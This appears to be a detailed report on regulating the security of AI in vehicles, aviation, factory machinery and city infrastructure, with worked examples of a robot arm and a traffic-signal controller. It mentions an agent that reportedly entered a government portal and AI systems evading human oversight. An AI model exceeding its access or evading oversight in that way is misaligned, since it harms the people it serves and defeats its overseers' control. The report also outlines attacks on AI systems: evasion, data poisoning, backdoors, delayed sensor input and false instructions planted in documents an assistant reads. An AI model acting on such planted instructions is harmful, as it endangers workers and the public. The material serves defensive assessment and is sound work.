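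Average crash rates would also be a poor way to detect an attack. Waymo's rate implies about 180 injury crashes over the whole period. If an attacker had caused five more, the total would have risen by less than 3%, too little to notice from the statistics alone. Regulators need the logs of individual incidents to detect an attack like this.

### New rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026 UNECE's vehicle forum adopted the first global rules for self-driving vehicles. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists the main requirements. The manufacturer needs an audited safety management system, credible tests, continuous monitoring after sale and a device in each vehicle that records safety data. The self-driving system must drive at least as well as a competent human. The vehicles covered include cars, buses and lorries, and the version for type approval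 is Regulation 185, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that, under the rules, the manufacturer presents a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. The rules set no single performance score. This approach suits a technology that changes quickly, but the result depends heavily on how well the authority can find flaws in the manufacturer's argument. The FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement by the international motoring federation, calls the rules a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology.

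Countries adopted the same text under two agreements. Members of the 1958 agreement, including the EU states, Britain and Japan, will accept each other's approvals. The United States, China and Canada voted under a 1998 agreement that has no mutual recognition (CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*). UN News expected the rules to take effect within about a month, but an official of the responsible working party told AFP they would start in January 2027. The later date is more plausible for Regulation 185, because members of the 1958 agreement have six months to object to a new regulation.

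Under the SELF DRIVE Act, a bill in Congress, American manufacturers could use the same kind of safety case without needing anyone's approval. NHTSA would prescribe what a safety case contains, and the manufacturer would certify that it had completed one and hand it over on request, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. A House panel advanced the bill by 12 votes to 11 in February (Briceno, 2026, *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*). The bill is also meant to override state restrictions and, depending on its final wording, could weaken the kind of permit that California used against both Cruise and Waymo.

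Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a second permission in addition to type approval. Ministers can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person monitoring it, and a named company must be responsible for how it drives. The Act makes it a crime for that company to withhold safety information or give false information, and a more serious crime if someone then dies or is seriously injured. A company in Cruise's position would have risked much more by leaving out the dragging. In 2025 the government said it aimed to have the full system running in the second half of 2027.

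China's binding security standard for vehicles, GB 44495-2024, has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026 and will extend to existing types in 2028. Like Regulation 155, it requires a management system, but it also specifies technical requirements and how to test them. Two Chinese laboratories should therefore reach more similar results than two European authorities would, but manufacturers may prepare only for the listed tests.

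### Aviation and delegated certification

Aircraft need approval from a state authority in both Europe and the United States. In November 2025 the EU Aviation Safety Agency proposed its first detailed requirements for trustworthy AI, with comments open until February 2026. They cover how a developer shows that a trained model does what it should and how people work alongside it. Separate EU rules already require aviation companies to manage information-security risks that could affect flight safety.

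The independence of state approval depends on who does the checking, as the Boeing 737 MAX showed. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work on its behalf because it does not have enough specialists. Boeing gave the MAX new flight-control software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading, and made the software more powerful during development. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides on pilot training. As a result, the manuals did not mention the software. Two MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

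After the crashes, Congress required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical systems to the FAA and gave the agency a say in which of their employees may act for it. The software was not AI and nobody had attacked it, but AI could make it more tempting for authorities to rely on manufacturers' employees, because an authority with few machine-learning specialists will find it hard to check a manufacturer's model without them. Someone relying on an approval should therefore find out who carried out each test, who employed them, and whether they could report a problem to the authority without going through their managers.

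## Manufacturing: AI in machinery and industrial control

An approval authority examines a car as one finished product, but a factory assembles its production line from many suppliers' machines and may keep them for 20 or 30 years. Some of the controllers on the line run software that its maker stopped patching long ago. Even where a patch exists, installing it can mean stopping production, retesting the machines and asking the supplier to confirm that they are still safe. Many factories therefore wait for a planned stop, which may be months away.

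Engineers call the computers and controllers that run physical processes "operational technology". An attacker who controls them can injure people as well as interrupt work. In 2017 intruders reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These devices were meant to shut the plant down before an explosion or a gas leak. The intruders were discovered because their code apparently caused a shutdown by mistake.

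Factories also have fewer authorities supervising their security than banks do. Under NIS2, authorities supervise most manufacturers only after seeing signs that they have broken the rules. The US government relies mainly on voluntary cooperation, and Britain does not list manufacturing as a critical sector. The EU's most detailed rules apply to the machines a factory buys.

### What a factory stoppage costs

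In late August 2025, intruders broke into the systems of Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), one of Britain's largest carmakers. JLR shut down its computers and stopped production at its British plants from 1 September. It began a phased restart on 8 October. An attack on an AI system that a plant cannot run without could stop production in the same way, although the JLR attack did not target AI.

The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British nonprofit that rates the severity of cyberattacks, estimated the cost to the British economy at £1.9 billion, with a range of £1.6–2.1 billion. It counted more than 5,000 affected organisations. JLR bore over half of the cost, and much of the rest fell on its suppliers and dealers. The Centre published the estimate two weeks after the restart began, so the figure depended on assumptions about how quickly production would recover.

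The stoppage cut vehicle production, and the Office for National Statistics first estimated that the fall in production took 0.17 percentage points off output in September, when the economy shrank by 0.1%. The government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to help JLR support its suppliers.

A security assessor in a factory has to consider attacks that stop production as well as those that injure someone. Machinery law deals almost entirely with injury and damage, and usually treats a stopped machine as safe.

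### A robot under the Machinery Regulation

Suppose a company sells a robot arm that picks up car seats. A machine-learning model uses the arm's camera images to find the next seat and to stop the arm when a person comes near. The arm, factory and layout below are invented.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It requires a notified body to assess safety functions that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The manufacturer can choose whether the notified body examines the design and a specimen, approves and monitors the company's quality system, or checks each unit individually. A factory that builds a machine for its own use has the same duties as any other manufacturer.

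The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026) specify that, where a machine has a built-in self-evolving system, the notified body assesses only that system. It could therefore examine a robot's vision system thoroughly without looking at the arm's controller or remote login. The manufacturer assesses those parts itself, so an operator should ask for evidence from both assessments.

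Without the new assessment, a factory can keep using a robot that its manufacturer lawfully sold before 20 January 2027, and dealers can resell it. If equipment lasts 20 years, much of the machinery in a factory in the 2040s could still have been built under the older rules.

### What counts as "self-evolving"

Most industrial vision models learn during development and then stay fixed until the supplier installs a new version. Lawyers and engineers disagree about whether such a model is "self-evolving".

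In the regulation's recitals, which explain its purpose, the European Union exempts software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A model that is fixed after training cannot learn on the factory floor, which supports exempting it, but nobody programmed its behaviour line by line. The European Union also justifies the outside check by citing the opacity and data dependence of the systems subject to it, and a fixed model has both characteristics.

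Intertek's *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery* argues for the broader reading, under which a model with fixed parameters may count if its training lets it respond flexibly to new inputs. Intertek sells AI assessment services, so it would gain customers if this reading prevailed. The broader reading fits the reasons for the rule better, but the narrower one fits the ordinary meaning of "evolving".

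The choice determines who assesses the robot's vision system:

| | Built into the robot | Sold separately as a safety component |
|---|---|---|
| The model counts as self-evolving | A notified body | A notified body |
| It does not | The manufacturer | The manufacturer, if it follows harmonised standards or common specifications that cover every relevant requirement; otherwise a notified body |

The last cell applies because the regulation separately lists devices that detect people. A robot maker that buys a vision component already assessed by a notified body does not need a second assessment just because it builds the component in.

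Official guidance may not arrive in time. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the group writing the European Commission's guide had not agreed on its text about AI safety functions by October 2026. The Commission's guide will not be binding. A manufacturer that plans to sell a robot in early 2027 can avoid the risk by going to a notified body, though this will be harder for small firms. About 98% of companies in the machinery sector are small or medium-sized, and under the regulation, notified bodies are to take their needs into account when setting fees.

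### Protection against corruption

All machinery under the regulation, whether or not it contains AI, must meet a new requirement called "protection against corruption". Connecting another device to the machine must not create a hazard. The manufacturer must identify the software and data that are critical to safety and protect them against accidental or deliberate changes. The machine must be able to show which safety software is installed and collect evidence of any intervention in its software or settings.

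Where the risks justify it, control systems must also withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could create a hazard. They must keep a record of interventions and safety software versions for five years. A self-evolving system must stay within its defined task and movement space, and the machine must keep data on its safety-related decisions for one year.

For the robot, these rules clearly cover someone who replaces the model file. Other attacks are less straightforward:

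- **Evasion:** A printed pattern on a jacket could make the model miss the person wearing it. Nobody has altered any software, but the requirement on malicious attempts could still apply if the manufacturer should have foreseen the attack.
- **Data poisoning:** Someone could tamper with the training images at the supplier's office, before the robot exists. The finished machine would then faithfully protect a model that was already compromised.
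- **Delay:** Safety engineers commonly assume that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second. An attacker who holds back the camera images by half a second lets a worker get 0.8 metres closer before the arm reacts. The model would still classify every image correctly.

An assessor should ask for a test of each. The European Union requires the manufacturer to take only those measures that protect the product's safety. An attack that makes the arm stop safely 100 times a day may therefore fall outside these requirements, even if it ruins the factory's output.

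The Commission's machinery experts endorsed the guide's provisional chapter on corruption on 5 November. A draft standard, prEN 50742, is meant to supply the technical detail. As under the AI Act, a certificate from a cited Cybersecurity Act scheme creates a presumption of conformity for the points it covers.

The Northern Ireland Assembly notes that the new regulation and its 2026 amendment also apply in Northern Ireland. Great Britain's machinery rules derive from the older directive. In the United States, no federal agency approves industrial robots before sale. Employers have a general duty to keep workplaces safe, but the workplace safety agency has no specific standard for robots, so buyers rely largely on voluntary industry standards and their contracts.

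### The Cyber Resilience Act and the requirements of 2028

The Cyber Resilience Act covers connected robots and controllers as well as software. Manufacturers will have to assess the security risks, sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and list each product's software components. They will have to provide security updates for at least five years, unless the product has a shorter expected life. The support period has to reflect how long customers can reasonably expect to use the product, so five years would be hard to justify for a robot designed to last 15. The buyer should get the end date of support in writing, because the factory may have to isolate the robot from its network after that date.

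Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report both severe incidents that affect a product's security and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. Unlike most of the Act, this duty also covers products already on the market. It may be the only new EU security duty that applies to a robot from 2015. But the Act does not require a factory to tell the manufacturer about an attack, so a factory that wants others to be warned should report problems to the manufacturer.

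The robot's manufacturer faces four dates:

| From | Law | What starts |
|---|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act | Reports of exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation | Third-party checks and protection against corruption |
| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act | The remaining duties, including updates |
| 2 August 2028 | Machinery Regulation, as amended | Requirements for high-risk AI |

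The last row results from Regulation 2026/1744, which requires the Commission to write equivalents of the AI Act's requirements into machinery law. These must reflect Article 15, the other technical requirements, and the duties on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* concludes that a manufacturer will in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act. Assessors should disregard older advice telling notified bodies to check machinery against the AI Act itself.

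Between January 2027 and August 2028, notified bodies will therefore assess self-evolving safety functions with no explicit legal requirement covering poisoning or evasion. Manufacturers could still use the final version of prEN 18282 to test for these attacks. Once the Official Journal cites AI Act standards, those standards will also support a presumption of conformity with the new machinery requirements until machinery has its own standards.

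The dispute over "self-evolving" also affects whether the 2028 requirements apply. They will cover only high-risk AI, and a system on the product route is high-risk only if the law requires a third-party assessment. If a fixed, built-in model does not count as self-evolving, the robot would probably avoid both assessment by a notified body and the new AI requirements.

The Cyber Resilience Act's shortcut to meeting Article 15 of the AI Act now has little direct use for machinery. It could still help the maker of an AI safety system for an industrial boiler, because pressure equipment is still directly subject to the AI Act's requirements. Robot makers will have to see whether the Commission includes a similar shortcut in machinery law.

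### Zones, conduits and security levels

Product law does not determine how a factory connects its machines. For that, many engineers use IEC 62443, a series of international standards for the security of industrial control systems. They group equipment with similar security needs into "zones" and identify the "conduits", the connections between zones. After a risk assessment, they give each zone and conduit a target security level:

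1. protection against accidental or casual misuse;
2. protection against deliberate attacks with simple methods and few resources;
3. protection against sophisticated attackers with moderate resources and knowledge of industrial systems;
4. protection against similar attackers with extensive resources and strong motivation.

The factory then compares the target with the level it has achieved. A component certificate shows only what the component can do when configured properly, so a controller capable of level 3 does not bring its zone to level 3 if the default password still works. A factory can keep using an old controller that cannot be patched by putting it in its own zone behind a firewall.

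The car-seat factory might have four zones. The safety zone, at level 3, contains an emergency stop, a laser scanner and a safety controller that can cut power to the arm. The control zone, at level 2, contains the robot controller. The vision zone, also at level 2, contains the computer that runs the model. The office zone, at level 1, contains a language-model assistant that helps technicians diagnose faults.

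| Connection | What the AI may send | What the connection blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Vision computer to robot controller | The position of the next seat | Any change to the limits on speed and movement |
| Vision computer to safety controller | A request to stop | Cancelling a stop or restarting the arm |
| Office assistant to robot controller | Nothing; it reads copies of fault logs | All commands |
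| Supplier's training server to vision computer | Nothing; an engineer checks and installs each new model during a planned stop | Automatic updates |

The robot controller checks each position against fixed limits, so an attacker who takes over the vision computer cannot send the arm through the safety fence. The laser scanner works independently of the cameras, so it should still stop the arm if a patterned jacket causes the vision model to miss a worker.

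Even with this layout, false positions within the permitted limits could make the arm drop or crush seats, and false stop requests could halt production. If staff need four minutes to clear each stop, 15 false requests an hour would keep the arm idle. The factory needs an alarm for unusual numbers of stops and a way to run the arm without the vision model, such as at low speed behind a closed fence.

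IEC 62443 security levels cover areas such as logins, software integrity and data flows. They do not measure how easily someone can fool a model, so the vision zone needs a separate evasion test even if it achieves security level 4.

### International guidance on AI in operational technology

In December 2025, CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. The guidance is voluntary. The agencies ask operators to understand the risks of AI, check whether they need it for the task, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and ways for the system to fail safely.

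Its most specific advice is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. It also recommends sending data out of the control network without giving outside AI systems permanent access to it. The car-seat factory follows both recommendations by giving its assistant copies of the logs but no connection to the robot.

The agencies also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment manually. They advise operators to ask vendors about AI in their products, because an update to an ordinary controller can add AI features that the operator did not request. The principles set no criteria for passing, but an assessor can use them as a list of questions.

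### Limited, observable and reversible authority

A survey by Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reaches a similar conclusion from research on critical infrastructure. The team, from the Australian research agency CSIRO, reviewed 226 sources on frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems such as language models and agents. Manufacturing is not one of their example sectors, but many factories share the conditions they describe, such as continuous operation, old equipment and short testing windows.

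They argue that for high-risk, safety-critical or irreversible actions, an AI system's authority should by default be limited, observable and reversible. The system might start in read-only mode and gain permissions in stages, while staff can see what it does and switch to a fixed procedure. They reason that AI can act faster than people can check it, and that an operator under pressure may accept a plausible but wrong recommendation.

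One of their scenarios shows why human approval alone is a weak safeguard. An attacker alters a document that an electricity company's assistant consults. The assistant recommends an unsafe switching action, and a tired operator with incomplete information accepts it because it looks like normal procedure. In the car-seat factory, an attacker could similarly plant a false instruction in a maintenance manual, and a technician might disable the laser scanner on the assistant's advice. The safety controller should prevent the arm from running at full speed without the scanner, whoever gives the order.

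The case for limits is based more on reasoning than on experiments. Only 23 of the sources dealt with failures that spread from one system to another, compared with 157 on what AI lets attackers and defenders do. Thapa and colleagues list architectures for limiting AI authority as a subject for future research. Limits can also make an AI system less useful. If it needs approval for every small change to an oven's temperature, it may save little energy.

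A factory can give an AI assistant more authority over actions that staff can easily undo. It might let the assistant adjust an oven by two degrees without approval, because an engineer can restore the old setting before the next batch. Releasing a chemical into a reactor or cutting a metal part needs a stricter check because staff can't undo either action. Staff also need to practise working without the assistant. The factory could switch it off for one shift each month and have technicians diagnose faults from the logs and manuals.

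## After approval: changes to the system and incident reports

A security assessment describes a system at the time of testing, but AI systems rarely stay the same for long. Providers retrain models on new data, and a supplier may replace a model on its own servers without telling the customer. Attackers also invent new methods, so a system can become easier to attack even if nobody changes it.

The provider of the city's traffic-signal controller, for example, retrains its vision model every three months. If we assume, for illustration, that each retraining has a 5% chance of introducing a weakness, the chance of at least one in three years (12 retrainings) is 1 − 0.95^12, or about 46%.

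Under the EU AI Act, a notified body's certificate lasts at most five years for AI in products and four years for systems on the Annex III list. The controller has no certificate, only a declaration that its provider signed after doing its own assessment. The declaration has no expiry date, so the city needs another way to tell when the assessment is out of date.

### Monitoring and new assessments under the AI Act

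Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to monitor it for as long as it is in use. The provider collects and analyses data on the system's performance and checks that it still meets the Act's requirements, including those on cybersecurity. Much of the data has to come from operators, so if the city never sends the provider its log of near misses, the provider could truthfully report that it knows of no problems.

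The provider needs a new conformity assessment if it makes a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change after sale that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Recital 128, which explains the rule, is broader and covers changes that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. The recital is not binding, but its wording suits security better, because a provider often cannot know whether a change has weakened the system without testing it.

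Changes that the provider planned and assessed in advance do not require a new assessment. The FDA's change control plans for medical devices work similarly. An assessor should reject a plan to "retrain the model periodically" if it does not limit how far the model's behaviour may change.

An operator that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes the provider of the modified version under Article 25, with all of a provider's obligations. A hospital whose engineers adjust a triage tool could therefore become responsible for assessing it.

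Other EU laws define "substantial modification" differently. Under the Machinery Regulation, it is an unplanned change that affects safety by creating a hazard or increasing a risk. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, it is a change that affects whether the product meets the Act's security requirements or that alters the product's intended purpose. An update that weakened the encryption on a robot's remote login without putting anyone in danger could be substantial under the Cyber Resilience Act but not under the Machinery Regulation.

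### When a changed system is still the same system

In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, Ferrario (2026) considers how to decide whether an updated system is legally a new one. In one example, a hospital uses AI to sort emergency patients into high and low priority. An outbreak of respiratory disease changes the mix of patients, so the provider retrains the model every night for about a month. It also adds fairness constraints and a new kind of explanation, while the hospital's engineers make changes of their own. Accuracy stays stable. The provider says the system is the same, but many clinicians want a full and costly reassessment.

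Ferrario proposes that a system remains the same if three things do not change: its function, the list of commitments that define proper functioning (such as accuracy, robustness and fairness), and an overall score for how well it meets them. The provider altered the triage tool's commitments, so by this test the tool is probably a new system, unless the original documents allowed for the changes.

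The proposal would help assessors by making providers write down their promises in advance. The overall score is riskier for security because a gain in accuracy can hide a loss of resistance to attacks. Suppose the score is the average of a model's accuracy and the share of attacks it resists. If accuracy rises from 90% to 98% while resistance falls from 98% to 90%, the score stays at 94%, although attacks succeed five times as often. A provider that uses such a score should also set a minimum for each component. Ferrario presents the idea as a conceptual aid, not a validated compliance procedure.

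In the example, the provider has licensed its tool to twelve healthcare institutions. If one of them finds a flaw, the others need to know whether they have the same system, but the AI Act contains no explicit test for this. Comparing the hashes of the model files shows whether the models are identical, but not whether the institutions are equally exposed, since one may let outsiders submit data and another may not.

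### When to test again

The legal definition tells a provider when it needs a new conformity assessment. Operators need a lower threshold for repeating individual tests, because many changes that create a weakness will not count as substantial modifications. These triggers are a practical starting point:

| Change | What to repeat | The usual objection |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on new data | Poisoning checks and a short evasion test | Accuracy did not fall |
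| A different base model or hosted model | All the attack tests | The supplier has already tested it |
| A new data source, tool or permission | Attacks through the new route | The model has not changed |
| A newly published attack | That attack, adapted to the system | It works only in a laboratory |
| A security patch | A quick check before installation, fuller tests afterwards | Testing delays the repair |
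| The loss of a safeguard, such as night staff | The estimate of how much harm an attack could do | That is the operator's business |

The objection about retraining has some merit. The 299 drives in the controller's first assessment took about 50 hours, and a provider that had to repeat them every quarter might retrain less often and leave customers with a worse model. It could instead run 59 drives with new patterns after each retraining, which takes about ten hours, and repeat the full test once a year. If all 59 attacks fail, the result supports an attack success rate below 5%, which is less assurance than the full test provides. The provider would still need these shorter tests even if the model's accuracy stayed stable, because stable accuracy would not reveal a backdoor.

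The operator of a hosted model may not notice when the supplier changes it. A contract can require the supplier to give notice and let the operator stay on a fixed version for a time. The operator can also send the model the same questions every night and look for a sudden shift in the answers. The supplier's own tests are useful but do not cover the operator's documents, permissions and safeguards. The same reasoning applies to new permissions, which can make an unchanged model much more dangerous.

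A newly published attack does not require a new conformity assessment, because it is not a modification to the system. The provider must still consider it under its monitoring duties. Many published attacks depend on laboratory conditions, so the assessor should first ask what access the attacker needs. If the attack needs only a printer and a van, the city should test the system against it soon.

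Delaying an urgent patch for a month of tests would usually do more harm than good. Under the Cyber Resilience Act's recitals, a security update that lowers risk and does not change the product's intended purpose is not a substantial modification. Repairs to a model need more caution than ordinary patches because they can reduce its accuracy.

If the first assessment relied on someone watching the control room at night, its conclusion no longer holds once that person has gone. As providers rightly point out, they do not control an operator's staffing, and it is the operator who knows when such a change has happened.

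### A city's traffic stops

Suppose the lights at all 40 junctions turn red at 08:00 on a Tuesday and stay red. An intruder has used the maintenance contractor's remote login to replace the vision model and change the timing program's settings. The conflict monitors do not react, because no crossing streams of traffic have a green light. Staff blame a faulty update. At 15:00 an engineer finds that the model files do not match the provider's hashes and calls the provider. Traffic is moving again by evening.

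The deadlines depend on who is reporting and under which law:

| Law | Who reports | First notice | Fuller report | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider | 2 days for a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure; 10 days for a death; 15 days for other serious incidents | To follow if the first was incomplete | No fixed date |
| NIS2 | Operator | 24 hours | 72 hours | One month after the fuller report |
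| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturer | 24 hours | 72 hours | One month after the fuller report for a severe incident; 14 days after a fix is available for an exploited vulnerability |
| US: CIRCIA | Operator | 72 hours; 24 hours after a ransom payment | Promptly, if there is substantial new information | No fixed date |
| Australia: Security of Critical Infrastructure Act | The entity responsible for the asset | 12 hours for a significant impact on availability; 72 hours for lesser incidents | If the first notice was oral, a written one within 84 or 48 hours of it | None |
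| For comparison: DORA | Financial firm | 4 hours after classifying the incident as major, and at most 24 hours after learning of it | 72 hours after the first notice | One month after the fuller report |
| For comparison: US banking rule | Bank | 36 hours after determining that a reportable incident has occurred | None | None |

NIS2 already applies, through national laws. The city's road operator is a critical entity, which makes it an "essential" entity under NIS2 whatever its size. Its first notice is due by 08:00 on Wednesday and the fuller report by 08:00 on Friday, if the city recognised at once that the disruption was serious. The city should not wait for proof of an attack, because NIS2 also covers malfunctions that compromise a service. In the first notice, it only has to say whether it suspects malicious action.

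The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties are also in force. If the provider has to report the tampering, its first notice would be due by 15:00 on Wednesday, 24 hours after it learned of the incident. It must report if the intruder exploited a flaw in the controller's software. If the intruder used a stolen password, the product may have no vulnerability to report. The incident could still be reportable as "severe" if it introduced malicious code into the controller, but lawyers could disagree about whether a replaced model counts as code.

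Article 73 of the AI Act applies to this controller only from 2 December 2027, when the high-risk rules start. Even then, the two-day limit may not cover the incident. Stopping a city's traffic is a serious disruption, but arguably not an irreversible one, since the lights worked again the same evening. If an ambulance could not get through and a patient died, the ten-day limit would apply. If the attack caused no serious harm to anyone's health, to property or to the environment, the provider might not have to report it under Article 73. The article also requires less of providers of Annex III systems that have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws. A cautious provider would send an incomplete report within two days and let the authority decide.

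The American and Australian rules would not apply to a European city. In the United States, the reporting duties in CIRCIA, a 2022 law that CISA implements, begin only when CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for the rule and moved its target to May 2026, so an American operator should check its current status. CISA's 2024 proposal would cover local governments serving at least 50,000 people. The 72-hour reporting period would start when the city reasonably believed that a reportable incident had occurred, probably at 15:00 in this case, when the engineer found the altered files.

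Australia's reporting duty is in force and has the shortest deadline in the table for an operator outside finance. But the Australian law covers roads mainly as freight routes, so it probably doesn't cover ordinary city traffic signals. If the law did apply, the city would have to report by 20:00 the same day.

### A single place to report

By 2028, an attack like this could lead to eight reports in the EU: three from the city under NIS2, three from the provider under the Cyber Resilience Act and two under the AI Act. If the intruder also copied camera footage of identifiable people, data protection law could require another report.

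In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single entry point for incident reports, which ENISA would run. A firm would submit its information once and the system would pass it to the right authorities. The proposal covers NIS2, DORA, data protection law, the rules on electronic identification and the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. ENISA would build on the platform that manufacturers use for reports under the Cyber Resilience Act. The original proposal did not include Article 73, so the controller's provider would still have to report AI incidents separately.

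A common entry point for reports would save operators work during an incident, but it would also attract attackers because it would hold details of unrepaired weaknesses across Europe. Operators would still have to decide whether an incident is serious enough to report. Until ENISA opens the entry point, they need a list of every authority they report to and its contact details, stored where they can reach it when their own network is down.

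### The British amendment on AI incidents

Britain has chosen to add AI incidents to a general cyber law, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. On 12 October 2026 the government said it would explore changes to protect services such as hospitals and utilities from AI-related risks, including AI systems that evade human oversight. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) adds that officials will study how organisations could report near misses and how to respond to AI-agent incidents, which could spread faster than the emergencies governments usually plan for.

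The government tabled its amendment a week later, on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help the government find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. AI minister Kanishka Narayan had said the changes would ensure that serious AI incidents "can be properly reviewed" (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*).

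The powers may go well beyond reviewing incidents. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their platforms, require them to test their models and punish those that refuse. If an energy company used an American model, the law could cover the model's developer as a critical supplier. These powers would help investigators, because operators often have no access to the model that failed.

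Smith objects that Parliament had little time to examine such a wide power, and that developers might respond by withholding models from Britain. The article cites research finding that companies already delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. These figures show that Britain could lose access to models, but they predate the clause and don't measure its effect. The complaint about scrutiny is stronger, because the government plans to settle the details later through secondary legislation and consultation.

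The amendment therefore does not yet give operators a working procedure for reporting AI incidents. Later rules will have to specify which incidents and near misses count and what evidence operators must keep. The Bill also covers only essential services and their suppliers, so an attack on the AI in a car factory would probably fall outside it.

TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026) records a narrower proposal from February, an opposition amendment that would have required organisations to state in ordinary incident reports whether the incident involved a new kind of failure in a machine-learning system, even if they had prevented the harm. This would have added little work for operators. But a hospital may not know whether a failure is new to its sector, and a regulator that has seen many reports can judge this more easily.

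As of 5 December 2026, the amendment had not become law. The Commons considered the Lords' changes to the Bill on 24 November, and the Lords were due to consider the Commons' response on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

### Why incident reports fail

One problem with incident reporting is that the thresholds are vague. NIS2 covers incidents that cause, or could cause, "severe" disruption or "considerable" damage, and two operators can easily read those words differently. AI makes the problem worse because many attacks are trivial individually. If disguised vans trick the city's traffic lights 30 times in a month, the pattern is worth reporting even though no single case is. An operator can set its own reporting trigger in advance, such as three unexplained priority calls in a week.

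The British Bill would require a first notice within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours. It would also extend reporting to significant incidents that affect a system's security but have not yet disrupted the service. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) noted that changes in September broadened the reporting test further. These changes should give regulators earlier warning, but they will need enough staff to read the reports.

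Firms may also fear that a report will be used against them. Under NIS2, the mere act of reporting does not increase a firm's liability, and CIRCIA bars lawsuits based solely on a report. Neither law protects a firm from the consequences of poor security that the report reveals. Personal liability could make managers more careful to prevent incidents but less open about them. A proposed amendment to the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* would bring senior executives into the enforcement process. Regulators can encourage reporting by treating a prompt, honest report as a reason for leniency and concealing an incident as a separate offence. Cruise's fines, for example, were for omitting information from its crash reports.

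It can also be hard to tell an attack from a malfunction. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* summarises a warning from the British, American and allied cyber agencies that it may be harder to work out when and how an AI agent went wrong. For the traffic controller, an investigator could proceed as follows:

1. Copy the installed model, settings and logs before anyone restores the system.
2. Compare the hashes with those of the approved version. A difference that nobody can explain suggests tampering.
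3. Play the recorded camera images through a clean copy of the approved version. If the lights behave normally, the cause is probably in the altered files or settings.
4. If the approved version makes the same mistake, examine the images for signs of evasion and the training data for poisoning. An ordinary error is also possible.

The first step often conflicts with the pressure to get traffic moving. Article 73 will require the provider to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect the investigation. The city can avoid most of the conflict by keeping spare storage in each cabinet, so that copying takes minutes.

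All of these steps require logs. The AI Act will require providers and operators to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. That may be too short to trace a poisoning attack. If someone planted mislabelled clips in March and used the backdoor in November, the records from March could already have been lawfully deleted. The city should keep records of training data and model changes for as long as the model, or any version derived from it, is in use.

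Incident reporting also depends on someone checking the logs. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that mandatory reporting will achieve little unless organisations can see what their AI agents are doing as they run. She cited an OpenAI agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal, an incident that took months to detect and disclose. Her company sells monitoring tools, but her argument is sound, because a 24-hour deadline starts only when somebody notices the incident.

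Warnings can also reach customers late or look false. Under the British Bill, data centres and managed service providers would notify affected customers only after submitting the full report, which could be three days into an incident. Business Quarter also cites a survey in which 46% of British adults had doubted whether a message they received was genuine, though the survey came from an email company with an interest in the subject. An urgent email telling the city to install a new model could come from the provider or from the attacker. The city and the provider should agree in advance on a phone number for confirming such messages, and their contract should require the provider to notify the city within hours.

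Operators can find many of these problems by rehearsing. One witness told the UK Parliament in written evidence that organisations with certificates and comprehensive policies still suffer long disruptions, often because they have never tested their incident plans from start to finish. The city could run an exercise in which the control room loses its network and the provider does not answer the phone. Staff would have 24 hours to preserve the model, decide which laws apply and write the first notice.

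## Making operators aware of the risks

A city cannot report an attack on its traffic controller's AI if nobody in the control room knows that the controller contains any. Governments run awareness programmes to prevent this, but they tend to count what they produce, such as guides published and events held. A better measure is whether an operator can answer three questions afterwards:

- Which AI systems do we run?
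- What could an attacker do to them?
- Whom do we call if it happens?

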